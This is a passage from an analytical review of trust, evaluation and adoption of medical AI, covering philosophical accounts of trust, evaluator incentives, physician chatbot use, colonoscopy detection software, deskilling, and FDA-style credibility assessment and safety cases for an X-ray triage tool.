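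AlphaFold2 is also a favourable example because its errors are distances that anyone can measure, and people seldom argue about where an atom should be. In the hospital falls example, the evaluators would first have to decide which falls count as preventable, so they would be responsible for a value judgement as well as a measurement. Ortmann's approach at least makes clear whom to ask about that judgement, but honest testing doesn't make the judgement acceptable to patients.

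### Is reliability enough for science?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which they consider an indispensable aim of science. Even if AI were already more accurate and less biased than human researchers, they argue, depending on it would differ from depending on a human expert. When one scientist relies on another, somebody in the community still understands the work and can answer questions about it, whereas an AI system may produce a result that nobody in the community understands.

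They distinguish a verified finding, which has passed checks that scientists accept, from an understood one, which people can also explain, defend and contest. A computer may verify a long AI-written proof well before anyone understands it. They want researchers to state in their papers whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and to disclose when later work depends on an unexplained one.

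Much of this is compatible with Ortmann's position. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can use verified findings that nobody understands, such as a drug that works in trials for unknown reasons. Their argument about the aims of science therefore gives scientists a reason to keep working on a result, but not to doubt it.

Their argument that good past performance does not guarantee accuracy in new areas does bear on trust, because checking a system's accuracy there requires people who can judge its output without relying on the same system. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) similarly warns that scientists would become worse at identifying errors if theories became incomprehensible. In the case of the scrambled protein, researchers recognised AlphaFold2's confident prediction as unrealistic because they understood proteins, not because they understood AlphaFold2. An honest evaluator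 without that knowledge could have missed the problem. Ortmann's trustworthy evaluators therefore have to understand the subject, which becomes harder to ensure if AI does the work through which scientists usually learn it.

Heidari and Mohseni also describe what answering for AI-assisted work could involve. A named person would endorse each conclusion for reasons she can state, and would have real authority to reject what the AI proposed. Examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers would show whether she could defend the work without the AI's help. This requires more than a signature, since the scientist must understand her conclusion, but it is more realistic than Koskinen's demand because she need not understand every step inside the network.

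### Can a patient trust a machine?

Koskinen treats it as settled that only people can be trusted in the full sense, and some philosophers of medicine agree. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) compares a burglar with a patient. The burglar relies on a homeowner's habit of going out at nine every Monday. The patient is confident that the doctor who has treated his chronic illness for 15 years will try to relieve his pain. Both rely on someone, but only the patient counts on the other person's goodwill and sense of obligation. An AI system has no motives and can't have obligations, so Hatherley concludes that we can rely on it but not trust it.

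Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion in 2020. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), he considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a calculation about what the other party will do, whatever that party's motives. AI could be trusted in this sense, but Ryan thinks this is only reliance. The affective and normative accounts require motives or moral responsibility, which AI lacks.

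Other philosophers think we can trust objects, and Koskinen describes two such accounts. C. Thi Nguyen holds that one kind of trust is an unquestioning attitude, such as a climber's attitude to her rope. Philip Nickel holds that to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that we are entitled to rely on it. Robertson (2025) defends a related view in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, that a good record can make it appropriate to trust an AI system that nobody can explain.

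These views differ less than they seem to when applied to a patient whose radiologist relies on an X-ray tool. Whichever view is right, she needs evidence that the tool works, and only people can answer for it if it doesn't. On Hatherley's view, she trusts the radiologist, who relies on the tool. On Nguyen's, she might also trust the tool if she stopped questioning it, but people can stop questioning things that are unsafe, as a climber might with a rotten rope. Koskinen therefore separates whether anyone feels trust in an instrument from whether they have good grounds to rely on it. On Nickel's view, the patient believes she is entitled to rely on the tool, and if it fails her, she will have to complain to the hospital or the manufacturer.

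Hatherley also worries about trust in doctors. He argues that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will come to rely on AI where they used to trust doctors. In the thesis that includes the article, he adds that calling machines trustworthy could make it harder to hold anyone accountable when the machines harm patients. Patients would then struggle to trust clinicians who did not seem to answer for the tools they used.

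The second worry is more convincing than the first. Family doctors have long deferred to laboratories about blood tests, and patients don't seem to trust them less for it. These doctors still decide which test to order, whether the result makes sense and what to do next, and they can answer for those decisions. A patient has reason to complain if her doctor defers to a tool without finding out whether it works. But some tools leave the doctor no decision to make. When the X-ray tool clears a scan that no radiologist sees, if the patient trusts anyone, it has to be the hospital that chose to work this way.

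### Choosing between experts

That patient probably can't assess a validation study, and she may not know that one exists. She has to depend on other people instead, and they may disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and he identified five kinds of evidence that might help. The dispute between Epic and the University of Michigan over the Epic Sepsis Model shows how useful each kind would be to a novice such as a hospital trustee with no training in statistics.

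| Evidence | In the sepsis dispute | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | Epic blamed the choice of alert threshold, which cannot explain a low AUC | The trustee may need help to see this |
| Agreement from other experts | Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model | They may not have tested it |
| What other experts think of the two sides | The Michigan study had passed peer review | Reviewers rarely repeat the analysis |
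| Interests and biases | Epic sells the model | Researchers also benefit from a striking result |
| Track records | Results elsewhere ranged from slightly worse than chance to as good as Epic had stated | They took years to appear |

Goldman warned that agreement is weak evidence if people simply repeat one another. Similarly, the sepsis model's adoption by hundreds of hospitals is weak evidence that it is trustworthy if they took it because it came with their records software.

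Alvin Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust, and explained how she could judge one without being an expert. She may be unable to follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether it happens when predicted. Patients have fewer such chances to check medical AI. A patient can't see whether a tool has missed an early tumour, and even her hospital may not find out for years. She can more easily judge whether the hospital kept a plain commitment, such as a promise to report its failures.

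The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 BBC Reith Lectures were about trust, argues that people should aim to trust those who deserve it, not simply to trust more. To do this, they need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in a form they can assess. A hospital that puts a 200-page validation report on its website is being open, but gives most patients nothing they can use. O'Neill also warns that targets and audits can push professionals to satisfy inspectors instead of serving the public. The same could happen to developers who must pass an evaluation, and to evaluators who must complete a certain number each year.

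### When patients have reason for distrust

Some patients already have evidence against trusting the institutions that ask for their trust. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) object to treating this distrust as a defect in the patients. They cite an algorithm, widely used in US hospitals to allocate care, that referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients. If Black patients distrust hospitals that used it, the obvious remedy is to fix the hospitals.

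De Proost and Pozzi start from Hawley's account, on which we distrust someone if we believe she has a commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. Hawley didn't think this distinction between trust and reliance was needed for institutions. De Proost and Pozzi think it is, and they change the account in two ways. First, a patient can distrust a hospital and still rely on it, because many people lack the power to avoid those they distrust. Second, distrust can be appropriate where there is no commitment, if there ought to be one. A patient who has good reason to think her health system isn't committed to caring properly for people like her is right to distrust it, even though it has broken no promise to her.

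De Proost and Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, a system that American clinicians use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. If a woman in severe pain gets a high score, her doctor may believe the score over her own account. De Proost and Pozzi argue that she can't contest the score because she has no effective way to clear her record or learn which factors produced it. Some of this opacity comes from the institution. Even a perfectly transparent algorithm would not help her if nobody at the hospital could tell her who could correct a mistake.

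A study that found the scores accurate on average would not settle the patient's complaint that nobody will listen if her own score is wrong, but it should make some difference to what she believes about the scores. De Proost and Pozzi's argument can justify distrust of an institution without showing that its tools are inaccurate, and if she refused every tool her hospital used, she might lose a good one. Their argument rests on philosophical analysis and other people's reports, so it doesn't show how many patients are in her position.

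Distrust, like trust, can be well or badly founded. On a standard like Jacovi and Miller's, a patient's distrust is warranted if it would change when the institution changed. De Proost and Pozzi suggest that hospitals begin by acknowledging what they have done wrong, and adapt their rules to the different people they treat. An apology gives patients some evidence of commitment, but a procedure that corrects wrong scores would give them much more.

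### What counts as evidence about an evaluator

People who can't assess a test themselves can still ask what sort of evaluator would have approved the tool if it were bad. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that an approved tool is good = odds beforehand × (chance of approving a good tool / chance of approving a bad one).

Suppose that half the tools on offer are good.

| Evaluator | Approves good tools | Approves bad tools | Approved tool is good |
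|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Lenient | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The lenient evaluator rarely rejects a good tool, but its approval gives an outsider little evidence that a tool is good. The rate at which an evaluator approves bad tools matters most, and three facts about the evaluator can help an outsider judge that rate.

Independence is one of them. Laux and colleagues feared that under the EU's proposal, developers would choose and pay their own evaluators. An evaluator in that position has a reason to move from the first row towards the second. A second opinion is worth having only if it is independent of the first. If two strict evaluators each test a tool and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a tool approved by both is good rises from 90% to about 99%. If the second evaluator only reads the first one's report, the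 chance stays at 90%.

A track record can show how strict an evaluator is, but only if it includes rejections. Suppose that 90 of every 100 tools are good. If an evaluator approves everything, 90% of the tools it approves will still be good. If a stricter one approves 81 good tools and one bad one, the figure will be about 99%. An outsider can't tell the two apart from their successes alone. She also needs to know how many tools each rejected and how many approved tools later failed.

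The record must also be for the right kind of work. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have often taken markers of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they don't suit. She considers AI tools that evaluate research especially prone to this. A body's excellent record of testing whether scanners are electrically safe doesn't show that it can judge whether software finds tumours.

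Sanctions matter because they change an evaluator's incentives. Suppose that approving a bad tool would bring in €200,000 of future business and that there is a 5% chance that anyone would find out. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than €200,000 / 0.05, or €4 million. A €100,000 fine would not deter an evaluator that made this calculation. Better detection would also help, since raising the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the penalty needed to just over €400,000. However, sanctions should apply only to dishonesty and carelessness, because an evaluator that faced ruin for an honest mistake would start to reject good tools too.

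Whether or not trust must be moral, sanctions also give patients a reason to want someone to answer for a system. A biologist who has tested a model thoroughly on her own proteins has direct evidence that it works, and the threat of punishment adds little to that evidence. A patient has no such evidence, so her best reason to believe that a tool works may be that someone independent tested it and would lose a great deal by lying about the results.

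She also needs someone to answer for the tool if it fails. Even a tool that deserves its approval will sometimes miss a tumour. If it misses hers, her trust may have been entirely justified, but she will still want to know what happened, and whether the hospital will compensate her and check the other scans the tool cleared.

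## What happens to adoption when trust and test results come apart?

Most doctors started using AI without waiting for an independent evaluator's approval. In the American Medical Association's annual survey of US physicians, 81% used AI at work in 2026, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72% for the same survey, which is still nearly double the 2023 figure. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

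Many US doctors use OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from the medical literature and links to the articles. It is free to any verified US physician and carries advertisements, many of them from drug companies. The company says about 65% of US doctors used it in April, according to NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Doctors often started using it without their hospitals' involvement. In 2025 executives at Mount Sinai learned from OpenEvidence's leaders that a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly, according to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*. ChatGPT may be more popular elsewhere. In a survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, including the US, 83% used ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*.

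Patients have taken up AI more slowly. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. About a fifth of those who used it for health said the cost of seeing a doctor was a major reason.

Little independent evidence supported such wide use. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found 11 peer-reviewed evaluations of OpenEvidence up to January 2026, when the company was reporting that over 40% of US physicians consulted it daily. The tool did best on questions that guidelines cover and was less consistent on complex cases. It did not invent citations, but it sometimes misinterpreted the articles it cited. It also tended to confirm doctors' decisions rather than change them, which would make it seem trustworthy to anyone who judges a tool by whether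 it agrees with them.

### General-purpose models against clinical tools

On 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot version of a reference work that doctors have used for years, with three general-purpose models. Dennstädt describes the study's three stages in *Medicine*. The systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, the collection of exam questions, and 500 from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against physicians' criteria. They then answered 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's own GPT system during their work. Twelve US physicians rated those last answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer without knowing which system had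 written it.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general-purpose models did best at every stage, and on the doctors' questions the clinical tools did no better than the AI summary at the top of a Google search. The safety ratings did not differ significantly.

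The three columns are not equally good evidence. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, and the models may have seen the questions in training. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers raised this problem and that the researchers responded by adding the doctors' questions. Spichak also reports that a panel of three AI models assessed the benchmark answers, which is especially worrying for HealthBench because its answers are open-ended.

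The doctors' questions are the best of the three, but doctors had chosen to put them to a general-purpose model. UpToDate also refused to answer 19% of them, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models. A refusal wastes a doctor's time but is less dangerous than a wrong answer. If the raters gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give would have averaged about 3.7, as high as any other system's.

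OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, had been turned down, and had not disclosed this. Oermann stands by the study and says the team made the disclosures the journal required. The physicians rated the answers blind, so a conflict of interest could hardly have affected their ratings, though it could have affected the choice of questions.

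A second study soon reached the opposite result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians chose the better of two answers to questions in their own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. On HealthBench questions, which came from neither company's users, OpenEvidence's margin fell to 14 points.

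None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians. About 1% completed the evaluation, and half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among the physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

Feng and colleagues also had the general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the three models' combined rankings were almost unrelated to the physicians'. This is a good reason to give the HealthBench column in the table less weight than the last column.

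In each study, the better-scoring system was the kind that doctors had originally asked the questions. Perhaps doctors already know which questions suit which tool. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. The studies also differed in their raters, scoring and model versions, so the source of the questions may not fully explain the results. Neither study measured whether doctors made better decisions. Both are already out of date, because by September OpenEvidence had released new models, one of which scored 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

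### Why doctors chose the clinical tools

Most US doctors who use OpenEvidence started before either comparison appeared, so the comparisons can't be why they chose it. Oermann's team suggested another reason, writing that clinical tools "may carry institutional legitimacy" (quoted in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). A Mississippi doctor who considers himself an AI sceptic told *The New York Times*, in the article that the Miami Herald republished, that he was reassured that the answers came only from peer-reviewed work. Others like the references and the layout. The app is also free and complies with US patient privacy law.

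Some of these reasons are good. A hospital may forbid doctors to type patients' details into an ordinary chatbot, however accurate it is, and a link to an article lets a doctor check the answer. But doctors would probably have chosen OpenEvidence even if its answers had been slightly worse than ChatGPT's, as long as its journals, links and price had stayed the same. By Jacovi and Miller's standard, any belief that OpenEvidence was more accurate than ChatGPT was therefore unwarranted, even if Feng and colleagues later showed that it was true.

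### A tool with 44 trials behind it

Hospitals may also not use a tool that has good trial results. During a colonoscopy, computer-aided detection software analyses the camera image and marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried such a system for three months and then stopped using it.

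Its reason was a disappointing local result. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it. The local trial was too small to contradict the 44 trials, whose pooled rates imply that the software multiplies the odds of finding an adenoma by about 1.4. Stanford's estimate, presumably adjusted for differences between patients, was 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.56. That interval includes both no benefit and the full benefit found elsewhere.

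If the pooled result holds at Stanford, the software would help the unit find adenomas in about 80 more patients per 1,000. But it would find advanced growths in only about 12 more patients per 1,000, and nobody has shown that it prevents cancer or deaths. For this reason, the American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against it. So it is unclear whether Stanford is harming anyone by not using the software.

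The unit tested the software and might have kept using it had the result been better, so it would be wrong to call this distrust of AI. Other hospitals may leave a tool unused for different reasons, and a better test result would remove only some of them.

| Reason for not using a tool | Would a better test result help? |
|---|---|
| Doubt that it works here | Yes, if the test used local patients |
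| It costs too much | Only if it shows enough benefit to justify the price |
| Insurers won't pay for its use | Only if it persuades the insurers |
| It slows the work down | No, unless the test also measured time |
| Doctors fear being blamed for its errors | Not much, because the law stays the same |
| Distrust of any AI | Probably not |

Low use looks the same whatever its cause, so to find the cause, a hospital has to ask its staff why they rarely use a tool, or change one factor at a time. If doctors ignore a tool that is free, quick, and covered by their insurance, distrust becomes the more likely explanation.

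### Loss of skill

Doctors may also refuse AI because they fear losing their own skills, a concern for 88% of those in the AMA survey. The best-known evidence of such a loss is a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it for only some colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

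Chance is unlikely to explain the result, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed, although one difference would have been expected to raise detection, because more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

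*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline at a Japanese hospital. It followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 and analysed 4,712 patients, half of whom had colonoscopies without the software. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept up their performance without it, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The study was longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single hospital and, like the Polish study, was observational.

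Commenting on the Polish study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably does one part. They think this is safe if hospitals schedule regular practice with the software off. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter. That seems right. One Polish study and one Japanese study give a hospital reason to monitor its doctors' unaided performance, but not to abandon AI.

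How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose that it raises detection by *g* percentage points above the doctors' original level, that their unaided detection falls by *d* points, and that they use it in a share *q* of colonoscopies. Patients gain on average only if

*qg* > (1 − *q*)*d*, or *q* > *d* / (*g* + *d*).

With the pooled gain of 8 points and the Polish loss of 6, doctors would have to use the software in more than 43% of colonoscopies for the gain to outweigh the loss. Budzyń's team also raise the possibility that exposure to AI had worsened the performance of doctors in the trials' control groups, which would make the software look better than it is. If those doctors had already lost 6 points, the real gain would be only 2, and doctors would have to use the software in more than 75% of colonoscopies.

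Some skills may stop mattering. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says surgeons could later deal with many of those complications without open surgery. His example applies less well to a doctor whose job is to catch the software's mistakes, because if she can no longer find an adenoma by herself, she loses her main way of noticing that the software has missed one.

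### Should policy try to increase trust?

Governments, companies and professional bodies often try to build trust in AI so that people will adopt it. The AMA, for example, presents clear liability rules as a way to increase physicians' trust in AI and their use of it. The case for such policies is strongest where a tool works and people reject it for bad reasons. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers with far fewer readings. If a screening service's radiologists refused to use that system simply because they disliked AI, they would have more work and find fewer cancers. People who never try a tool also can't learn from experience that it is good. Patients will never be able to read validation studies, so someone has to reassure them.

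Reassurance increases the use of bad tools as well as good ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 tools are good and 20 are bad, and that full use of a good tool does one unit of good while full use of a bad one does five units of harm. A campaign that raises the use of every tool by 20 percentage points adds 16 units of good and 20 of harm, so it leaves patients worse off even though most tools are good. If hospitals instead receive reliable test results, and use of the good tools rises by 20 points while use of the bad ones falls by 20, patients gain 36 units.

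Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who deserve it, rather than simply trust more. We can apply her point to a policy by asking whether it would raise trust just as much in a tool that didn't work. Advertising would, and so would a training course that only praises AI. Independent validation would not, if the validators are willing to fail a tool. According to TechTarget, 66% of physicians in the AMA survey said that validation by a trusted body, with continuous monitoring, would help them adopt AI, and 70% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Good privacy protection is worth having for its own sake, but it would make doctors readier to use an inaccurate tool as well as an accurate one.

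A liability law that protects doctors whenever they follow an approved tool encourages them to use all approved tools, including the bad ones. A law that makes developers pay for their tools' errors would also reassure doctors, but it would cost the makers of bad tools more than the makers of good ones.

None of these policies would do much to change use that doesn't depend on trust. A patient who asks a chatbot about her chest pain because she can't afford a doctor may already doubt its answer, and a campaign to lower her trust would not give her anyone else to ask.

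## What would evaluations have to do differently?

Most evaluations score a system on a set of test cases. A hospital then has to work out whether the score supports any decision it wants to make about the system, often without knowing who the test patients were or how its staff would use the system. Researchers and regulators have proposed ways to fill each of these gaps. The evidence that they work is stronger for some than for others, and all of them take time or money.

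### Starting from the claim

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) starts from the decision instead of the test. It is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or properly made, and it has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
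3. Assess the risk that a wrong output will lead to harm.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk depends on how much influence the model has compared with other evidence, and on how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose and which must stay under observation for 24 hours. The risk is high because the model has a lot of influence and a wrong decision could have severe consequences. In the other, a model checks from images whether vials hold the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount would also be serious, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every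 batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium.

The FDA expects a stricter pass mark and more detail when the risk is higher. It asks for a confidence interval for every performance figure, and for test data independent of the training data, for example from a different trial or health system. If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more, change the model, add safeguards or abandon that use of the model. It can also bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model. A benchmark ranking offers no way to reduce the model's role, although a mediocre model may be useful in a smaller one.

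The guidance defines credibility as "trust, established through the collection of credibility evidence", in a model's performance for a particular context of use. This trust is mainly the regulator's, not that of the patients who will take the drug.

The guidance is non-binding and still a draft. Drug Discovery News listed it as awaiting finalisation in mid-2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the pace of the FDA's AI work is uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer have left.

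There is also little evidence that the framework leads to better decisions. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions that had AI components. But there seems to be no study comparing decisions made with and without the framework. The framework's main ideas come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers can check such a model against known physical laws, which they can't do with most neural networks, so the standard's record is only a partial guide to how well the framework works.

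The main objection is that the framework organises the evidence but doesn't specify how much is enough. It also lets a company understate its model's influence. For example, the company might say that a doctor will check every output, but if she has ten seconds for each and accepts nearly all of them, the model's influence is high. A regulator could ask the company to measure influence by changing some of the outputs in a simulation and counting how often the doctors' decisions change too.

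### An argument for one X-ray tool

The FDA wrote this framework for drugs, but a hospital could use it for the X-ray tool that reports normal scans without a radiologist. Suppose the hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 4,000 are abnormal. If the Finnish results hold there, the tool will clear about 13,100 scans, including eight abnormal ones.

This is a high-risk use because the tool alone decides which X-rays a radiologist doesn't need to read, and a missed tumour can kill. The hospital's claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. For example, the hospital might claim that the current version of the tool can be allowed to report adults' X-rays that it judges normal, because it will judge no more than one in 200 of the abnormal X-rays at this hospital to be normal.

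One in 200 would mean up to 20 missed abnormalities a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the radiologists miss now and what they would do with the time they saved, and patients may have views on both. Goisauf (2025), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, reports on an expert workshop and recommends involving everyone affected at every stage of a system's life. (The workshop itself consisted of 14 academics.)

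Engineers have long written structured arguments of this kind, called safety cases, for nuclear plants and railways. The hospital's safety case might have five parts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tool clears at most one in 200 abnormal scans here | A test on 3,000 abnormal scans from the hospital's archive | The radiologists who labelled the scans overlooked the same abnormalities |
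| It is not much worse at finding the most dangerous diseases | A separate count for early lung cancers | The archive holds too few of them |
| Radiologists still read the flagged scans carefully | A trial period with the tool in use | Staff take more care while someone is watching |
| Nobody with a stake in the result ran the tests | A university team did so, with the right to publish | The team needs the company's goodwill to get the software |
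| The hospital will notice if the tool gets worse | Radiologists read 1,000 cleared scans a year | The decline is too small to show up |

The hospital can grade each piece of evidence much as Shen grades behaviour certificates. But the claim depends on all five rows being true. If the hospital is 95% sure of each one, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 77% sure of all five.

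The test should also be large enough that a tool that meets the hospital's standard will usually pass. By the rule of three, 600 abnormal scans without a miss would support the claim. But a tool as good as the one in the Finnish test would miss at least one of 600 about 70% of the time, so the hospital would usually reject it even though it met the standard. A test with 3,000 abnormal scans that allows up to eight misses is about as unlikely as the smaller test to pass a tool that falls just short of the standard, but it would pass a tool as good as the Finnish one about 85% of the time.

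### Testing people and systems together

When a person is involved in the decision, the FDA draft recommends evaluating the person and the model as a team. Bean and colleagues' trial is a good reason to do so before release, because people in it benefited much less from chatbots than one would expect from the chatbots' own scores.

The X-ray tool needs such a test even though nobody reads the scans it clears, because it changes the mix of scans that radiologists do read. At the hospital, the share of those scans that are abnormal would rise from 10% to 15%. Radiologists might read more carefully because every scan has been flagged, or they might get used to false alarms and read less carefully.

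The hospital could begin with a silent run, in which the tool processes every scan but only the testers see its output. This puts no patient at risk and shows whether the software works with the hospital's scanners, but it can't show how staff will react. To find that out, the hospital could show staff the output in randomly chosen weeks, then have other radiologists reread a sample of the flagged scans from weeks when staff saw the output and weeks when they didn't. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers small early studies of this kind, in which clinicians use a decision-support system on real patients.

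MASAI is the best evidence that researchers can test radiologists and software together on a large scale. The main objection to such trials is how long they take. MASAI's full results took nearly five years. A study lasting a few months can show whether staff ignore or misunderstand the tool, but it will seldom include enough patients to measure harm.

Evaluations of AI agents need a further change, because an agent takes many steps when assessing a patient and a benchmark usually scores only the last one. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, propose scoring the whole sequence of steps. Suppose two agents each correctly diagnose 90 of 100 patients with abdominal pain, but one orders a CT scan for 30 of the 100 and the other for all of them. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would rate the agents equally, although the second may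 have exposed 70 people to unnecessary radiation.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would judge agents on three things. Action appropriateness is whether each step makes sense at that point. Process safety is whether the agent avoids dangerous steps and omissions, such as recommending a drug without checking whether the patient can take it. Resource stewardship is whether it avoids needless tests, referrals and costs. Doctors can often treat the same patient well in several ways, so the researchers want panels of experts to define a range of acceptable practice instead of one correct path.

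Developers have already built simulated clinics for testing agents. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) used one called AgentClinic, in which a "doctor" model has up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient, request measurements and name a diagnosis. According to Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, the agents in that study did only slightly better than the plain models and used far more resources. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would have recorded the small gain but not the extra resources used.

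Nobody has yet shown that an agent's process score predicts what happens to patients. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients are poor stand-ins for real ones. If testers mark an agent down for departing from what doctors usually do, they will reward imitation, much as the Danish psychologists did when they trusted a program for agreeing with them. An agent that found a quicker and safer route would lose points unless the panel had thought of it. The panel could reduce this problem by reviewing unusual routes afterwards, without knowing whether a doctor or an agent had taken them.

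Regulators are still deciding how to handle devices that use generative AI. The FDA, for example, has asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to them, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### Local validation and monitoring

The Epic Sepsis Model's varied results are the best argument for testing a system on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. For the X-ray tool, this means running the test on 3,000 archived scans. The hospital then has to keep checking the system, because scanners, patients and software all change. In its draft, the FDA expects drug manufacturers to monitor a model's performance for as long as they use it and to decide in advance what would trigger a new test.

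Monitoring is harder for the X-ray tool than for most systems because no radiologist sees the scans it clears. The hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of 1,000 of these scans each year before the reports go out. That would use less than 8% of the readings the tool saves. The hospital could also commit in advance to withdrawing approval if radiologists found three or more missed abnormalities in the sample.

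| Share of abnormal scans the tool flags | Misses expected among 1,000 cleared scans | Chance of finding three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8%, as in the Finnish test | 0.6 | 2% |
| 99.5%, the limit in the claim | 1.5 | 20% |
| 98% | 6 | 94% |

The check would rarely reject a good tool and would almost certainly catch a serious failure. But if the tool's performance fell just below the limit, the hospital would probably not notice for several years, which is the weakest part of its argument. To detect that decline reliably within a year, radiologists would have to read about 10,000 of the 13,100 cleared scans, so the tool would save hardly any work.

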